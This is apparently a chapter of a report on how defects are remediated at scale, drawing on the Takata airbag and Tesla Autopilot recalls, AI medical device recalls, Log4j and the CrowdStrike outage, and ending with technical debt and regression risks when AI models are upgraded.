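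In September 2016 a 50-year-old woman died in California after the airbag inflator in her 2001 Honda Civic burst. She was the eleventh confirmed victim in the United States. Honda had first recalled the car in 2008, but Automotive Fleet reported that nobody had completed the repair. NHTSA had counted 18 such deaths in the United States by January 2021 and 28 by 2025.

### When the supplier cannot pay

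In January 2017 Takata agreed to plead guilty to wire fraud for giving carmakers false test data. It also agreed to pay $850 million to carmakers, $125 million to injured people and a $25 million fine, a total of $1 billion. In June it filed for bankruptcy with liabilities of about $15 billion, according to Tokyo Shoko Research, a credit-research firm. That is roughly $150 for each of the nearly 100 million inflators under recall worldwide. This figure is only a crude guide to the cost of a repair, because the liabilities include Takata's ordinary debts and leave out much of what carmakers spent themselves.

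Key Safety Systems, an American company with a Chinese owner, bought most of Takata's business apart from the inflators for about $1.6 billion in 2018 and became Joyson Safety Systems. What remained of Takata became TK Global, which dealt with the inflators. The government had required Takata to accept an independent monitor, and the monitoring continued after the bankruptcy. Buretta (2020) wrote *Update on the State of the Takata Airbag Recalls* as monitor of both successors.

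The repairs continued because American law requires carmakers to repair defective cars for free, even if a supplier made the faulty part. Carmakers could then claim against Takata, but they recovered little. Split among the 67 million American inflators, the whole $850 million would have come to less than $13 each, hardly enough to cover a mechanic's time, so carmakers bore most of the cost.

Companies that build products on an AI model would be in a similar position if its provider went bankrupt. They would have the defective component in their products and a claim against a firm without money. With a hosted model, they might also lose the only organisation able to retrain it, whereas carmakers could order inflators from Takata's competitors.

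### What counts as repaired

Carmakers report to NHTSA every quarter how many recalled products they have remedied. This number includes products that were inspected and needed no repair. Carmakers separately report how many owners the notices did not reach and how many vehicles were scrapped, stolen or exported.

Suppose a carmaker recalls 1,000 cars. It repairs 700, learns that 100 have been scrapped and cannot trace the owners of another 50. Its completion rate is 700/1,000, or 70%. If it leaves out the scrapped cars, the rate is 700/900, or 78%. If it also leaves out the 50 cars whose owners it cannot trace, the rate rises to 700/850, or 82%, although those cars may still be on the road. NHTSA's total for Takata includes inflators "repaired or otherwise accounted for", which in this example would be 800/1,000, or 80%.

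The denominator can change as well. In December 2018 carmakers had replaced two-thirds of the Takata inflators then under recall, but only half of those that eventually were. Using the final 67 million throughout gives a more consistent curve:

| Date | Inflators replaced or accounted for | Share of the final 67 million |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | 5.3 million | 8% |
| December 2016 | 12.5 million | 19% |
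| December 2018 | 33.3 million | 50% |
| January 2021 | About 50 million | 75% |

Takata airbag repairs were fastest in the middle years of the recall. Carmakers replaced about 10 million inflators a year in 2017 and 2018, when parts were easier to get. NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2020) gives 7.5 million for 2019, and its report a year later gives nearly 5 million for 2020. Repairs slowed even though about 17 million defective inflators were still outstanding at that point.

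### Why the last quarter is difficult

Owners who read their mail and use a dealer bring their cars in first. The remaining cars tend to be older, and many have changed hands. NHTSA reported at the end of 2018 that when two carmakers found a new address for a recalled car, 73% of the time it was because the car had a new owner. Earlier letters had therefore gone to people who no longer owned the car and couldn't get the airbag replaced. Other owners receive the notice and ignore it. Across the industry, older cars have much lower repair rates, which was a particular problem for this recall because the airbag defect gets worse with age.

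Takata was an unusually large recall, but repair rates also level off in ordinary ones. Automotive Fleet's *NHTSA Wants to Boost Recall Completion Rates* (2015) cites research showing that consumers get only two-thirds of defective cars repaired, a rate NHTSA called "unacceptably low". Krisher puts the normal rate at 75% within 18 months of the announcement. As a rule of thumb, a quarter to a third of recalled cars stay unrepaired.

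In December 2016, NHTSA gave all 19 carmakers 90 days to submit plans for reaching more owners (Claims Journal, 2016). Carmakers sent mechanics to people's homes, pressed dealers to contact owners directly and asked state motor vehicle departments for help. NHTSA ran a campaign in the eight highest-risk areas and published each manufacturer's repair rate. Repair rates across all the companies rose by 30% during 2018.

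It is hard to tell which of these measures worked, because carmakers adopted several at once while the supply of parts was improving. The monitor's report for 2018 credits the carmakers' joint efforts with "thousands of repairs", when 16.7 million inflators had yet to be replaced. But the differences between carmakers suggest that effort, or at least the kind of customer, mattered. Although the defect and the regulator were the same, one carmaker had completed over 90% of its Takata repairs by the end of 2020, while six had completed less than 70%.

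### Two million cars without a visit to the dealer

Tesla can repair its cars' software over the air, by wireless download. In December 2023 it used this method to recall just over two million cars in the United States, almost all it had sold there. The defect concerned Autopilot, which steers the car and controls its speed while the driver is supposed to supervise. NHTSA had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers appeared to have misused the system in a foreseeable way. Tesla conceded in its recall filing that Autopilot's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse", as quoted in Reuters' *Tesla recalling 2 million US vehicles over Autopilot safeguards* (2023).

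Diagnosis took much longer than delivery. NHTSA had been investigating for more than two years. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), it began presenting its concerns to Tesla on 16 October 2023, and Tesla filed the recall eight weeks later. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows how quickly the update then spread among 2,031,220 cars:

| End of | Completion rate | Cars still unrepaired |
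|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 89.7% | 209,254 |
| June 2024 | 94.4% | 113,627 |
| September 2024 | 97.6% | 48,789 |
| December 2024 | 98.1% | 37,703 |
| December 2025 | 98.8% | 23,728 |

Tesla updated 90% of the recalled cars in under four months, while an ordinary recall takes 18 months to reach 75%. Tesla's progress then slowed, as it does in ordinary recalls. It updated 57% of the cars still waiting in the third quarter of 2024, but 7% of those still waiting in the last quarter of 2025. Some of the remaining cars have probably left the road. Tesla's form lists no scrapped, stolen or exported cars, which is implausible for two million vehicles going back to 2012.

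These figures are a reason not to assume a constant pace when estimating how long an AI repair would take. Even when the owner has almost nothing to do, the time taken to repair the first 90% of units is a poor predictor of how long the last 1% will take.

### Whether the repair worked

On 25 April 2024, less than five months after Tesla's recall, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) lists 20 crashes in cars that had received the remedy. Part of the remedy required the owner to opt in, and the driver could easily reverse it. Tesla had also released other updates that seemed to address the same problem but were not part of the recall.

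NHTSA covered the driver-facing camera and tested cars before and after the update. It could not identify a difference in when the warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). This is a serious criticism of how the update performs with the camera covered, but it does not show how the warnings behave when it is uncovered. The 20 crashes are also difficult to interpret without knowing how far the updated cars had driven or how many crashes would have happened without the update.

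Missy Cummins, an engineering professor who studies driver assistance, doubted that better monitoring could solve the problem. Cummins told Fortune (2024) that a driver can face the road while their mind is "a million miles away". If Cummins is right, a repair that doesn't change how the driver and car share the driving will have a limited effect.

The inquiry appears to have still been open in October 2025, when CBT News described Autopilot as under investigation. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Tesla (2026) said regulators were still requesting information about Autopilot, but did not name this inquiry. It also said that, to its knowledge, no agency had found wrongdoing by Tesla in any ongoing investigation.

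An update also doesn't undo earlier harm. In August 2025 a Florida jury awarded $129 million in compensation for a 2019 crash involving Autopilot, held Tesla 33% responsible, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla's share of the compensation plus the punitive damages is about $243 million, and the company has appealed. In the equation for the cost of remediation, this amount is part of L, the harm and lost service. L in this case could easily exceed the cost of writing and sending the software.

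Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had an even higher completion rate but possibly a worse result. Its cars sometimes drove past stopped school buses with flashing red lights. Waymo finished updating every affected car on 17 November 2025, more than three weeks before it filed the recall. But most of the incidents NHTSA identified in its investigation happened after that date, and on 6 November 2026 the agency opened an inquiry into the remedy. More driving or closer attention might explain some of the later reports, and NHTSA has not yet established the cause. Still, the 100% completion rate shows only that every affected car received the new software, not whether the software fixed the problem.

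Ford's repair for frozen rear-view camera images has had a similar problem. Dealers updated the software in certain Maverick pickups, but NHTSA then received five complaints of frozen images in repaired vehicles and opened an inquiry in October 2026. Five complaints may indicate a small remaining fault, which a completion rate could not have revealed.

In some cases the evidence suggests that a fix worked. In early 2022 Tesla released an update for cars that slowed down unexpectedly. NHTSA had 300 reports when it opened its investigation, compared with 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026, according to TMTPost's *美国结束了针对69.5万辆特斯拉汽车因意外制动问题而展开的2022年调查* (2026). Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reported that the regulator closed the case in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard. Confirming the improvement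 took four years. The fall in complaints is useful evidence because drivers notice when a car brakes for no reason, although some people may have stopped complaining. Complaints would be less useful for judging a fix to Autopilot, because few drivers would report that it had allowed them to stop paying attention.

Fast delivery is also risky because a faulty update can spread just as quickly. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers.

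### AI in medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than a thousand medical devices that contain AI, mostly for reading scans. Nearly all reach the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer must show that the device is substantially equivalent to an existing one but does not have to test it in a patient trial.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 of these devices against the FDA's recall records in November 2024. They found recalls for 60 devices, or 6.3%. Many had more than one, and the total was 182 recalls:

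| Cause given by the manufacturer | Recalls | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic or measurement errors | 109 | 935,063 |
| Delay or loss of a function | 44 | 755,647 |
| Physical hazards | 14 | 8,192 |
| Biochemical hazards | 13 | 76,257 |

About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared through 510(k). When the study ended, 108 recalls (59%) were still open, and 20 of those had been open for more than three years. The 59% counts open cases, not unrepaired units, so it isn't comparable to a car recall's completion rate. A manufacturer may have corrected almost all its devices before the FDA closes the case.

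Lee and colleagues also checked whether the manufacturer had reported clinical validation, meaning a test of the device on patients or their past records. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty. This association may not be causal, because a company that skips validation may also be careless in other ways, and validation would not necessarily have caught the faults that led to the recalls.

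A later analysis makes the link look weaker. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices until August 2024, so their data are no more recent. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, after a median of 458 days. Of the devices without a clinical performance study, 7.8% had a recall, compared with 2.6% of those with one. Ren and colleagues then used a statistical model that accounted for other characteristics and pulled weak effects towards zero. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, the model estimated a 4.9% risk of recall within a year without a study and 3.7% with one. The uncertainty ranges, about 2% to 17% and 1% to 13%, overlap almost entirely. The analysis included only 43 recalls, so the size of any benefit from validation remains unclear.

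The most often reported problem, affecting 12 of the 43 recalled devices, was that people used them in ways the manufacturer did not expect. Autopilot had this kind of defect too. A software change may not be enough to fix it, because doctors or drivers also have to change what they do.

Ren and colleagues found a much clearer difference between devices that combine software with hardware, 12.1% of which had a recall, and standalone software, 2.1% of which did. Hardware adds ways to fail, but Lee and colleagues warn that their own count excludes software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls, and the same omission could make standalone software look more reliable than it is. A routine update that corrects a diagnostic program may not appear in the recall records, so more AI devices have probably needed repair than either study suggests. The market has also grown since Lee and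 colleagues counted 950 devices. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* gives a higher total, and many of the newer devices have been in use too briefly for their faults to appear.

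## Log4j and CrowdStrike: a component nobody had listed, and an update sent too fast

Carmakers can usually look up which cars they fitted with a recalled part, even if they cannot find all the owners. The volunteers who maintain Log4j, which is free software, had no record of who used it when an engineer reported a serious flaw in November 2021. Companies had to search their own systems for it, often without knowing whether they used it, and four years later developers were still downloading millions of faulty copies. The security company CrowdStrike, by contrast, could reach its customers' computers within minutes, and in July 2024 it sent out an update that crashed about 8.5 million of them.

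### What Log4j does

Most programs keep a log, a running record of events such as failed logins and error messages. Log4j is a library, or ready-made code that programmers add to their own programs, for writing logs in Java programs. Because it is free and easy to use, developers have built it into thousands of other packages. A hospital might buy a scheduling program that contains a reporting tool, which in turn contains Log4j. Nobody at the hospital, and possibly nobody at the scheduling company, would know it was there.

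In July 2013 the Log4j team accepted a feature from a member of its community. It made Log4j check the text it was recording for a special kind of instruction and, if it found one, fetch data from the address in the text. That address could belong to an attacker's computer, and the data could be a program, which Log4j would run. Attackers only had to get their text into the log, for example by entering it as a user name on a login form. Prompt injection attacks AI models in a similar way.

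The main account of what followed is the *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the first investigation by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and industry experts. It concluded that a reviewer with the right security experience could have spotted the flaw in 2013, but the volunteers had no money for such a review.

### Four upgrades in 18 days

| Date in 2021 | Event |
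|---|---|
| 24 November | An engineer at Alibaba Cloud reports the flaw privately to the Apache Software Foundation, which supports Log4j |
| 5–6 December | Apache adds a repair to the public source code and prepares a test release |
| 9 December | A Chinese security firm posts about the flaw on WeChat |
| 10 December | Apache releases version 2.15.0, earlier than planned |
| 14 December | Version 2.16.0 fixes a second flaw |
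| 17 December | The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, gives civilian federal agencies two weeks to deal with the problem |
| 18 December | Version 2.17.0 fixes another flaw |
| 28 December | Version 2.17.1 fixes one more |

Apache's developers work in public, and the firm behind the WeChat post may have worked out the flaw from the test release of the repair. The Cyber Safety Review Board considered this a reasonable hypothesis but could not confirm it. One technology company saw a jump in scanning for vulnerable machines less than two hours after the flaw became public. Five days later, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, was seeing 400 attempted attacks per second.

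A company that installed 2.15.0 on the first day still had to decide whether to install each of the three later releases. A company that installed all four paid the repair and verification costs, f and v in the remediation cost equation, up to four times per system. When an upgrade was impossible or a supplier had not yet provided one, engineers deleted the faulty file, blocked suspicious traffic or disconnected the machine. Some of these stopgaps did not fix the underlying problem, so engineers had to return to the same systems later.

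One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks. At $1,000 for an eight-hour day, the rate for the engineers at the hypothetical insurance firm, those hours would cost about $4.1 million. The figure covers only one department and doesn't separate searching from repairing. The work also delayed other jobs, including the repair of other vulnerabilities, and the equation doesn't account for that delay.

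Attacks through Log4j seem to have done less harm than experts feared. By July 2022 the Cyber Safety Review Board knew of no significant Log4j attack on critical infrastructure. But many organisations did not record such attacks, and most did not have to report them, so the lack of known attacks is only moderate evidence that few succeeded.

### How many faulty copies remain

The Board called Log4j an "endemic vulnerability" and expected faulty copies to remain in use for "perhaps a decade or longer". The best later figures come from Sonatype, which runs Maven Central, the main public source of Java libraries, and sells tools for managing such components. In early 2022, about three months after the first repair, 41% of Log4j downloads were of versions older than 2.15.0, according to HEAL Security's *Over 40% of Log4j Downloads Are Vulnerable Versions of the Software*. Sonatype's *Log4j in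 2025* (2025) put the share at 13% of about 300 million downloads, or nearly 40 million. ITPro's *The open source ecosystem is booming thanks to AI* reported a later count of 42 million for the same year.

The share fell from 41% to 13% in about three and a half years, halving roughly every two years. At that pace it would drop below 1% around 2033, some 11 years after the repair, which fits the Board's estimate. But two data points cannot show whether the pace is constant, and in vehicle recalls the last units took disproportionately long.

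Downloads are also an imperfect measure of what is in use. An automated system may download the same old version every time it rebuilds a program, and researchers download faulty versions on purpose. But a forgotten server that has run the same copy since 2020 does not appear in the figures.

A free, corrected version of Log4j was available throughout. Infosecurity Magazine's *Log4Shell Downloaded 40 Million Times in 2025* reports Sonatype's explanation that developers still download flawed versions because they choose a version once and never look at it again, or don't see that another component brings Log4j with it. Among the countries with the most developers, the flawed share of downloads ranged from 8% in Brazil and France to 29% in India. Since the corrected version was available everywhere, this gap suggests that habits and tools matter.

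### Parts lists for software and AI

A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a list of the components in a program. With complete lists, a company could have searched for "Log4j" and found the affected programs in minutes, instead of compiling an inventory during the emergency as many firms did for the year 2000 problem. But when the Cyber Safety Review Board spoke to groups representing organisations that already used SBOMs, none reported having used one to find Log4j in 2021. Suppliers described components in different ways and sometimes left out the version, so software could not reliably read the lists.

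Governments have pushed for wider use of SBOMs. US executive order 14028, which President Biden signed in May 2021, included SBOM requirements. The Log4j crisis came seven months later, so it can at most have added urgency, although ITPro's *A concerning number of Log4j downloads are still vulnerable four years on* credits it with prompting the requirements.

An equivalent list for an AI product would name the model, its version, the model it was derived from, and the data used for any fine-tuning. The two main SBOM formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, gained fields for models and datasets in 2023 and 2024. Developers still have to fill them in, and only about half of the applications in the collection that Ma and colleagues published in 2025 stated which models they used.

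Even a complete AI parts list would not fully show which products a flaw affects. A provider can change a hosted model without changing its name, so the deployer's list would not show the change. If a developer distilled the model from a flawed one, the list will show this only if the developer recorded it. A list can show which products contain a flawed model, but not which of them use it in a way that triggers the flaw. In the equation, a good list lowers i, the cost of checking an integration, but someone still has to test the products to find q, the share affected.

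### How a mismatch of 20 and 21 crashed 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, uses a program called a sensor on each computer to watch for signs of an attack. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can see and block almost anything. An error in an ordinary program usually stops only that program, but an error in the kernel can stop the whole computer.

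CrowdStrike updated its sensors in two ways. It released new sensor code in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sent out small files of patterns that the sensor used to detect suspicious behaviour. CrowdStrike called these files Rapid Response Content and classed them as configuration data, not code. It did not release them in stages, and customers could not delay them.

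CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to February 2024, when the company added a new type of pattern. The type's definition had 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied values for only 20. This did no harm for months because CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases and the first four files it sent to customers all had a wildcard in field 21. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never read the missing value.

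On 19 July 2024, at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike sent out a pattern that specified a specific value for field 21. A checking program had approved the pattern because it used the definition with 21 fields. When the sensor tried to read the 21st value in a list of 20, it read memory beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, after 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. On average, it crashed about 109,000 computers a minute. Many belonged to hospitals, airlines and emergency services, so the disruption was far out of proportion to the share of machines affected.

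### Why withdrawing the file did not restore the machines

Computers that were switched off or offline during those 78 minutes were safe, because they received only the corrected file. Those that crashed already had the bad file on disk. The sensor loads early when Windows starts, so many computers restarted, read the file and crashed again before they could download the correction. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised customers to restart affected computers on a wired network, which connects faster than Wi-Fi, so that the download might finish before the next crash.

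When that failed, someone had to start the computer in a special mode and delete the file. If the disk was encrypted, they might first need its recovery key, a long code that the company had to look up for each machine. For a server rented in the cloud, an engineer could detach the virtual disk, attach it to a working server, delete the file and reattach the disk to the original server. Alternatively, they could restore the server from a copy made before 04:09.

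The faulty update was delivered for 78 minutes, and undoing it took about ten days. CrowdStrike introduced automated repair on 22 July. By its count, more than 97% of its Windows sensors were online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, when the remaining gap was within the normal week-to-week variation. These percentages include sensors that never crashed, so the recovery rate among the 8.5 million computers that crashed must have been lower.

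A provider can withdraw a bad version of a hosted AI model more easily, but a rollback does not restore files that a deployer's software agent has already deleted or reverse wrong payments it has sent.

### What the outage cost

The most quoted figure, $5.4 billion, comes from Parametrix, a company that sells insurance against outages. Its report *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) uses data from monitoring technology services and a model of financial losses, and estimates that the outage disrupted about a quarter of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. The average loss for an affected company was $44 million, but *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), also from Parametrix, gives a range from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines.

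Parametrix produced its $5.4 billion estimate of direct losses with a model five days after the outage, not by adding up reported losses. The estimate excludes Microsoft, all companies outside the Fortune 500, and the knock-on losses of firms that depended on those affected. If it is about right, the worldwide total must be higher, so dividing it by all 8.5 million machines gives a minimum of about $635 per machine.

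Delta Air Lines reported its own losses, which provide a useful check on Parametrix's modeled estimate. Delta expected to lose $380 million in revenue and spend another $170 million, mostly on passengers' expenses and crews, according to Fortune (2024). That total of $550 million is nearly two-thirds of the $860 million that Parametrix estimated for all six Fortune 500 airlines. Either the estimate was too low for airlines or Delta's losses were exceptionally large.

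Delta's week appears to have been exceptional. It cancelled about 7,000 flights in five days, while United cancelled about 1,500, as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) reported. Delta's staff had to restart 40,000 servers by hand, and the system that assigns crews to flights was slow to recover. The servers also needed time to synchronise after they restarted, according to Fortune (2024), so repairing them did not immediately restore the airline's operations.

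The labour was cheap by comparison. If each of the 40,000 servers took half an hour to repair, labour at $1,000 a day would cost $2.5 million, less than half a percent of Delta's reported losses. Nearly all the cost of the CrowdStrike failure was L, the harm and lost service during the repair, whereas the known costs of Log4j were mostly engineers' time.

Delta's chief executive wanted CrowdStrike to compensate the airline. A lawyer for CrowdStrike replied that its liability should be less than $10 million, according to Fortune's *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024). That is under 2% of the loss Delta reported. The two companies were still in dispute a year after the outage. CrowdStrike's standard contracts limit its liability, and an AI deployer with a similar contract should expect to bear most of L itself, even if the provider caused the failure.

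### What CrowdStrike changed

CrowdStrike corrected the number of fields and made the sensor check the length of a list before reading from it. It also added tests that put a real value in every field. These changes prevent the same crash, but a different fault could still pass the tests, so the company also changed how it delivers pattern files. In its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), it promised to send them to a small "canary" group first and then to larger groups. By August it had set this up and let customers choose when and where to install the files.

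In September 2024 CrowdStrike was still releasing 10 to 12 content updates a day, according to IT Brew's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress for July outage* (2024). CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* also reports that sensors can now detect repeated crashes and switch the computer to safe mode without a technician. This addresses the most expensive part of the 2024 failure, the need to visit machines one by one.

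These ideas were not new. At a U.S. House hearing, Democratic congressman Eric Swalwell pointed out that the security firm Symantec had crashed customers' computers with a faulty update in 2007. Symantec then began releasing updates incrementally and built a way to roll computers back automatically. CrowdStrike adopted staged release for its pattern files only after its own failure in 2024.

### How staged release limits a bad repair

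Slow delivery leaves a flaw in place, as with Log4j, while fast delivery to everyone can spread a bad repair before anyone notices. Staged release is a compromise in which the provider sends the repair to a small group, waits to see whether anything goes wrong, and then sends it to more. If CrowdStrike had sent its file to 1% of the affected machines and waited two hours, it would have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million.

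How long to wait depends on how harmful the original flaw is. Suppose a provider has a repair for a million machines. There is a 2% chance that the repair is bad, and a bad repair costs $600 for each machine it reaches. The provider releases it to three groups, a day apart, and has a 90% chance of noticing a bad repair during each wait:

| Group | Machines | Day | Chance that a bad repair reaches the group |
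|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10,000 | 0 | 100% |
| Second | 100,000 | 1 | 10% |
| Third | 890,000 | 2 | 1% |

If the repair is bad, the average number of machines it damages is

10,000 + 0.1 × 100,000 + 0.01 × 890,000 = 28,900

With immediate release to everyone, the number would be a million. Multiplying by $600 and by the 2% chance gives an expected loss of $12 million for immediate release and about $350,000 for staged release, so staging saves roughly $11.7 million.

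Staged release also delays a good repair, leaving the old flaw on 100,000 machines for an extra day and on 890,000 for two, a total of 1.88 million machine-days. It is therefore worthwhile if the flaw costs less than about $6 per machine per day. A small error in a report might cost less than that. A weakness like Log4j's, on a server that attackers can reach over the internet, might cost far more, and the provider would then do better to release the repair at once or shorten the waits. With waits of two hours instead of a day, the threshold rises to about $75.

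Shorter waits help only if a bad repair causes visible problems quickly and the first group uses the broken part. CrowdStrike's earlier pattern files worked on customers' machines for months because none of the files used field 21. A crash is at least easy to notice. If a retrained AI model gives dangerous advice once in 1,000 relevant answers, and the first group asks 500 relevant questions an hour, there is a 37% chance that no such answer appears within two hours. When one appears, the user may not recognise it as wrong, so the provider needs people or a separate test to check the answers before sending the model to the next group.

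## Technical debt: why changing a model disturbs what is built on it

CrowdStrike's pattern file was faulty, but even a correct repair can break the products that receive it, because their developers have adapted them to the component's old behaviour. Software engineers treat this as a form of technical debt, the extra future work that design shortcuts cause. The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the comparison with a loan in 1992. The principal is the work of replacing the shortcut with a proper design, and the interest is the extra work that every change requires until somebody does so.

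Suppose a developer types the name of a language model into 30 files instead of one settings file. Moving the name to one place would take four hours, which is the principal of the debt. If the developer leaves it, each change of model takes two extra hours of searching and editing, which is the interest. After two changes of model, the extra work adds up to the four hours the move would have taken.

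### What the trillion-dollar totals count

Engineers can estimate the principal with a program that scans code for known bad patterns and assigns each a standard repair time. The program misses problems it has no rule for, such as a badly written prompt, so researchers also count the shortcuts that developers admit to in comments, such as "TODO: refine the prompt template". Aljohani and Do (2025), in *PromptDebt*, found 6,042 such comments in a January 2024 collection of Python files that use language models. About 5% of the files with comments contained at least one. In a sample of 998 that they sorted by hand, most of the debt was ordinary software debt. Categories specific to language models made up 18% of the sample, and the largest of these, prompts, made up 6.6%.

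*From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) argues that this method misses most prompt debt, because developers cannot admit to a fault that no test has revealed. That is plausible, but nobody has measured how much prompt debt goes unadmitted.

The best-known national totals come from an American industry group, the Consortium for Information & Software Quality (CISQ). CISQ (2018) called its figure for that year a "rough estimate" from public sources. It included technical debt in a headline total of $2.8 trillion, while the later reports list the debt separately:

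| Report | Cost of poor software quality, without debt | Technical debt |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $2.26 trillion | About $0.5 trillion |
| 2020 | $2.08 trillion | $1.31 trillion |
| 2022 | $2.41 trillion | $1.52 trillion |

On these figures the debt more than doubled between 2018 and 2020, while the cost of poor quality fell. A country's software is unlikely to deteriorate that much in two years, so a change in method probably explains most of the jump. Synopsys, a co-sponsor of the reports, mistakenly compared the $2.41 trillion cost with "$1.31 trillion two years ago", which was the debt figure. The cost two years earlier was $2.08 trillion, so it rose by 16%, not 84%.

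The totals in the debt column are principal. CISQ (2022) defines this debt as the cost of reworking suboptimal software, and EEDesignIt's *Cost of Poor Software Quality in 2020* describes it as "an additional future cost". A deployer who has to change a model needs to know the interest, which these totals do not include.

### Why a learned model makes the debt worse

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by D. Sculley and colleagues at Google, explains why systems with learned models are especially hard to change. The paper predates products built on large language models, but the mechanisms it describes still apply.

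Sculley and colleagues called one of these entanglement. A learned model mixes all its inputs, so engineers cannot change one part without affecting the rest of its behaviour. They summed this up as "changing anything changes everything". Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) give a recent example in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*. They had language models grade how well passages answered search queries, and compared the grades with human ones. On one set of queries, moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini cut the accuracy of a simple prompt from 56% to 36%, but raised the accuracy of a prompt with a detailed rubric from 39% to 45%.

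An undeclared consumer is a person or program that uses a model's output without the owner's knowledge. Suppose a support chatbot saves a summary of every conversation, and an accountant's spreadsheet counts how many contain the word "refund" each month. If a new model writes "reimbursement" instead, the count drops sharply, and nobody has warned the accountant because the spreadsheet was not in the inventory.

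A correction cascade forms when developers build corrections on top of a model's errors. The hypothetical insurance firm's model omits exclusions from its policy summaries. An engineer might leave the model alone and add a second request that appends the missing exclusions, and a third that shortens the result. If somebody later repairs the model, the exclusions appear twice and the shortening step may cut something important. The repair then makes the tool worse until an engineer removes the corrections.

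Sculley and colleagues also warned about unstable data dependencies, where a system relies on data that changes in character over time. Many AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out multi-step tasks) keep a history of earlier sessions, and one model may read a history that another wrote. In *New Model, Old Habits* (2026), researchers gave a larger Qwen model the history of a smaller one. On shopping tasks, the larger model then mentioned budgets and checking less often, almost as rarely as the smaller one did. A deployer who replaces a flawed model may therefore also have to delete the history that model wrote.

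### Prompts, parsers and tools fitted to one model

Developers often adjust a prompt by trial and error until it works, and the result may suit only the model they tried it on. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* gives the example of a stray "IMPORTANT!!!" whose purpose nobody remembers. It is less clear how well such prompts work on other models. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites earlier work in which the best prompt templates did not transfer even within one family of models. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), researchers optimised prompts for each of 11 models and tried them on the others, where they lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4%. But *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) reports that 31 of 49 transfers helped the receiving model, 16 hurt it and two changed nothing. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*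 (2026), shortened prompts usually worked on other models too, although one failed on all five. Most prompts still work on a new model, but a deployer has to test each one to find those that don't.

Other failures come from parsers, the code that extracts an answer from a model's text. Tursio sells a tool that turns questions into database searches. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Tursio tried GPT-4.5-preview, the model sometimes inserted messages such as "could not find", which Tursio's parser could not read.

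Agents depend on how their model uses tools, so software that suits one model can handicap another. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that most models edit files better when they can see line numbers, but Grok-4.20 confuses the numbers with the text. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes an agent system for research groups, found that adding a model from the same family required no changes to the surrounding software, but adding one from another family did. It also cites a benchmark in which a stronger model slightly improved a general agent but made several specialised agents worse.

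### Better on average, worse on some cases

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured what happens when a deployer switches to a new model and changes nothing else. They asked three successive OpenAI models each of 900 test questions 50 times, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if the share of correct answers moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance.

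| Upgrade | Type of question | Change in average score | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Following instructions | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |

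Performance on some questions got reliably worse in every row, even where the average rose. The 3.9-point loss on instructions shrank to 0.04 points when Xu and Wu ignored small deviations in format. A deployer would have suffered the whole loss if it used a strict parser, but would hardly have noticed it if its staff read the answers.

A quick test misses many of these changes. Xu and Wu found 202 reliable regressions across all their comparisons. When they drew one answer at random from each model, only 87 of the 202 showed a right answer turning wrong. But their percentages probably exaggerate the effect on easy work, because Xu and Wu chose tests that the models sometimes passed and sometimes failed.

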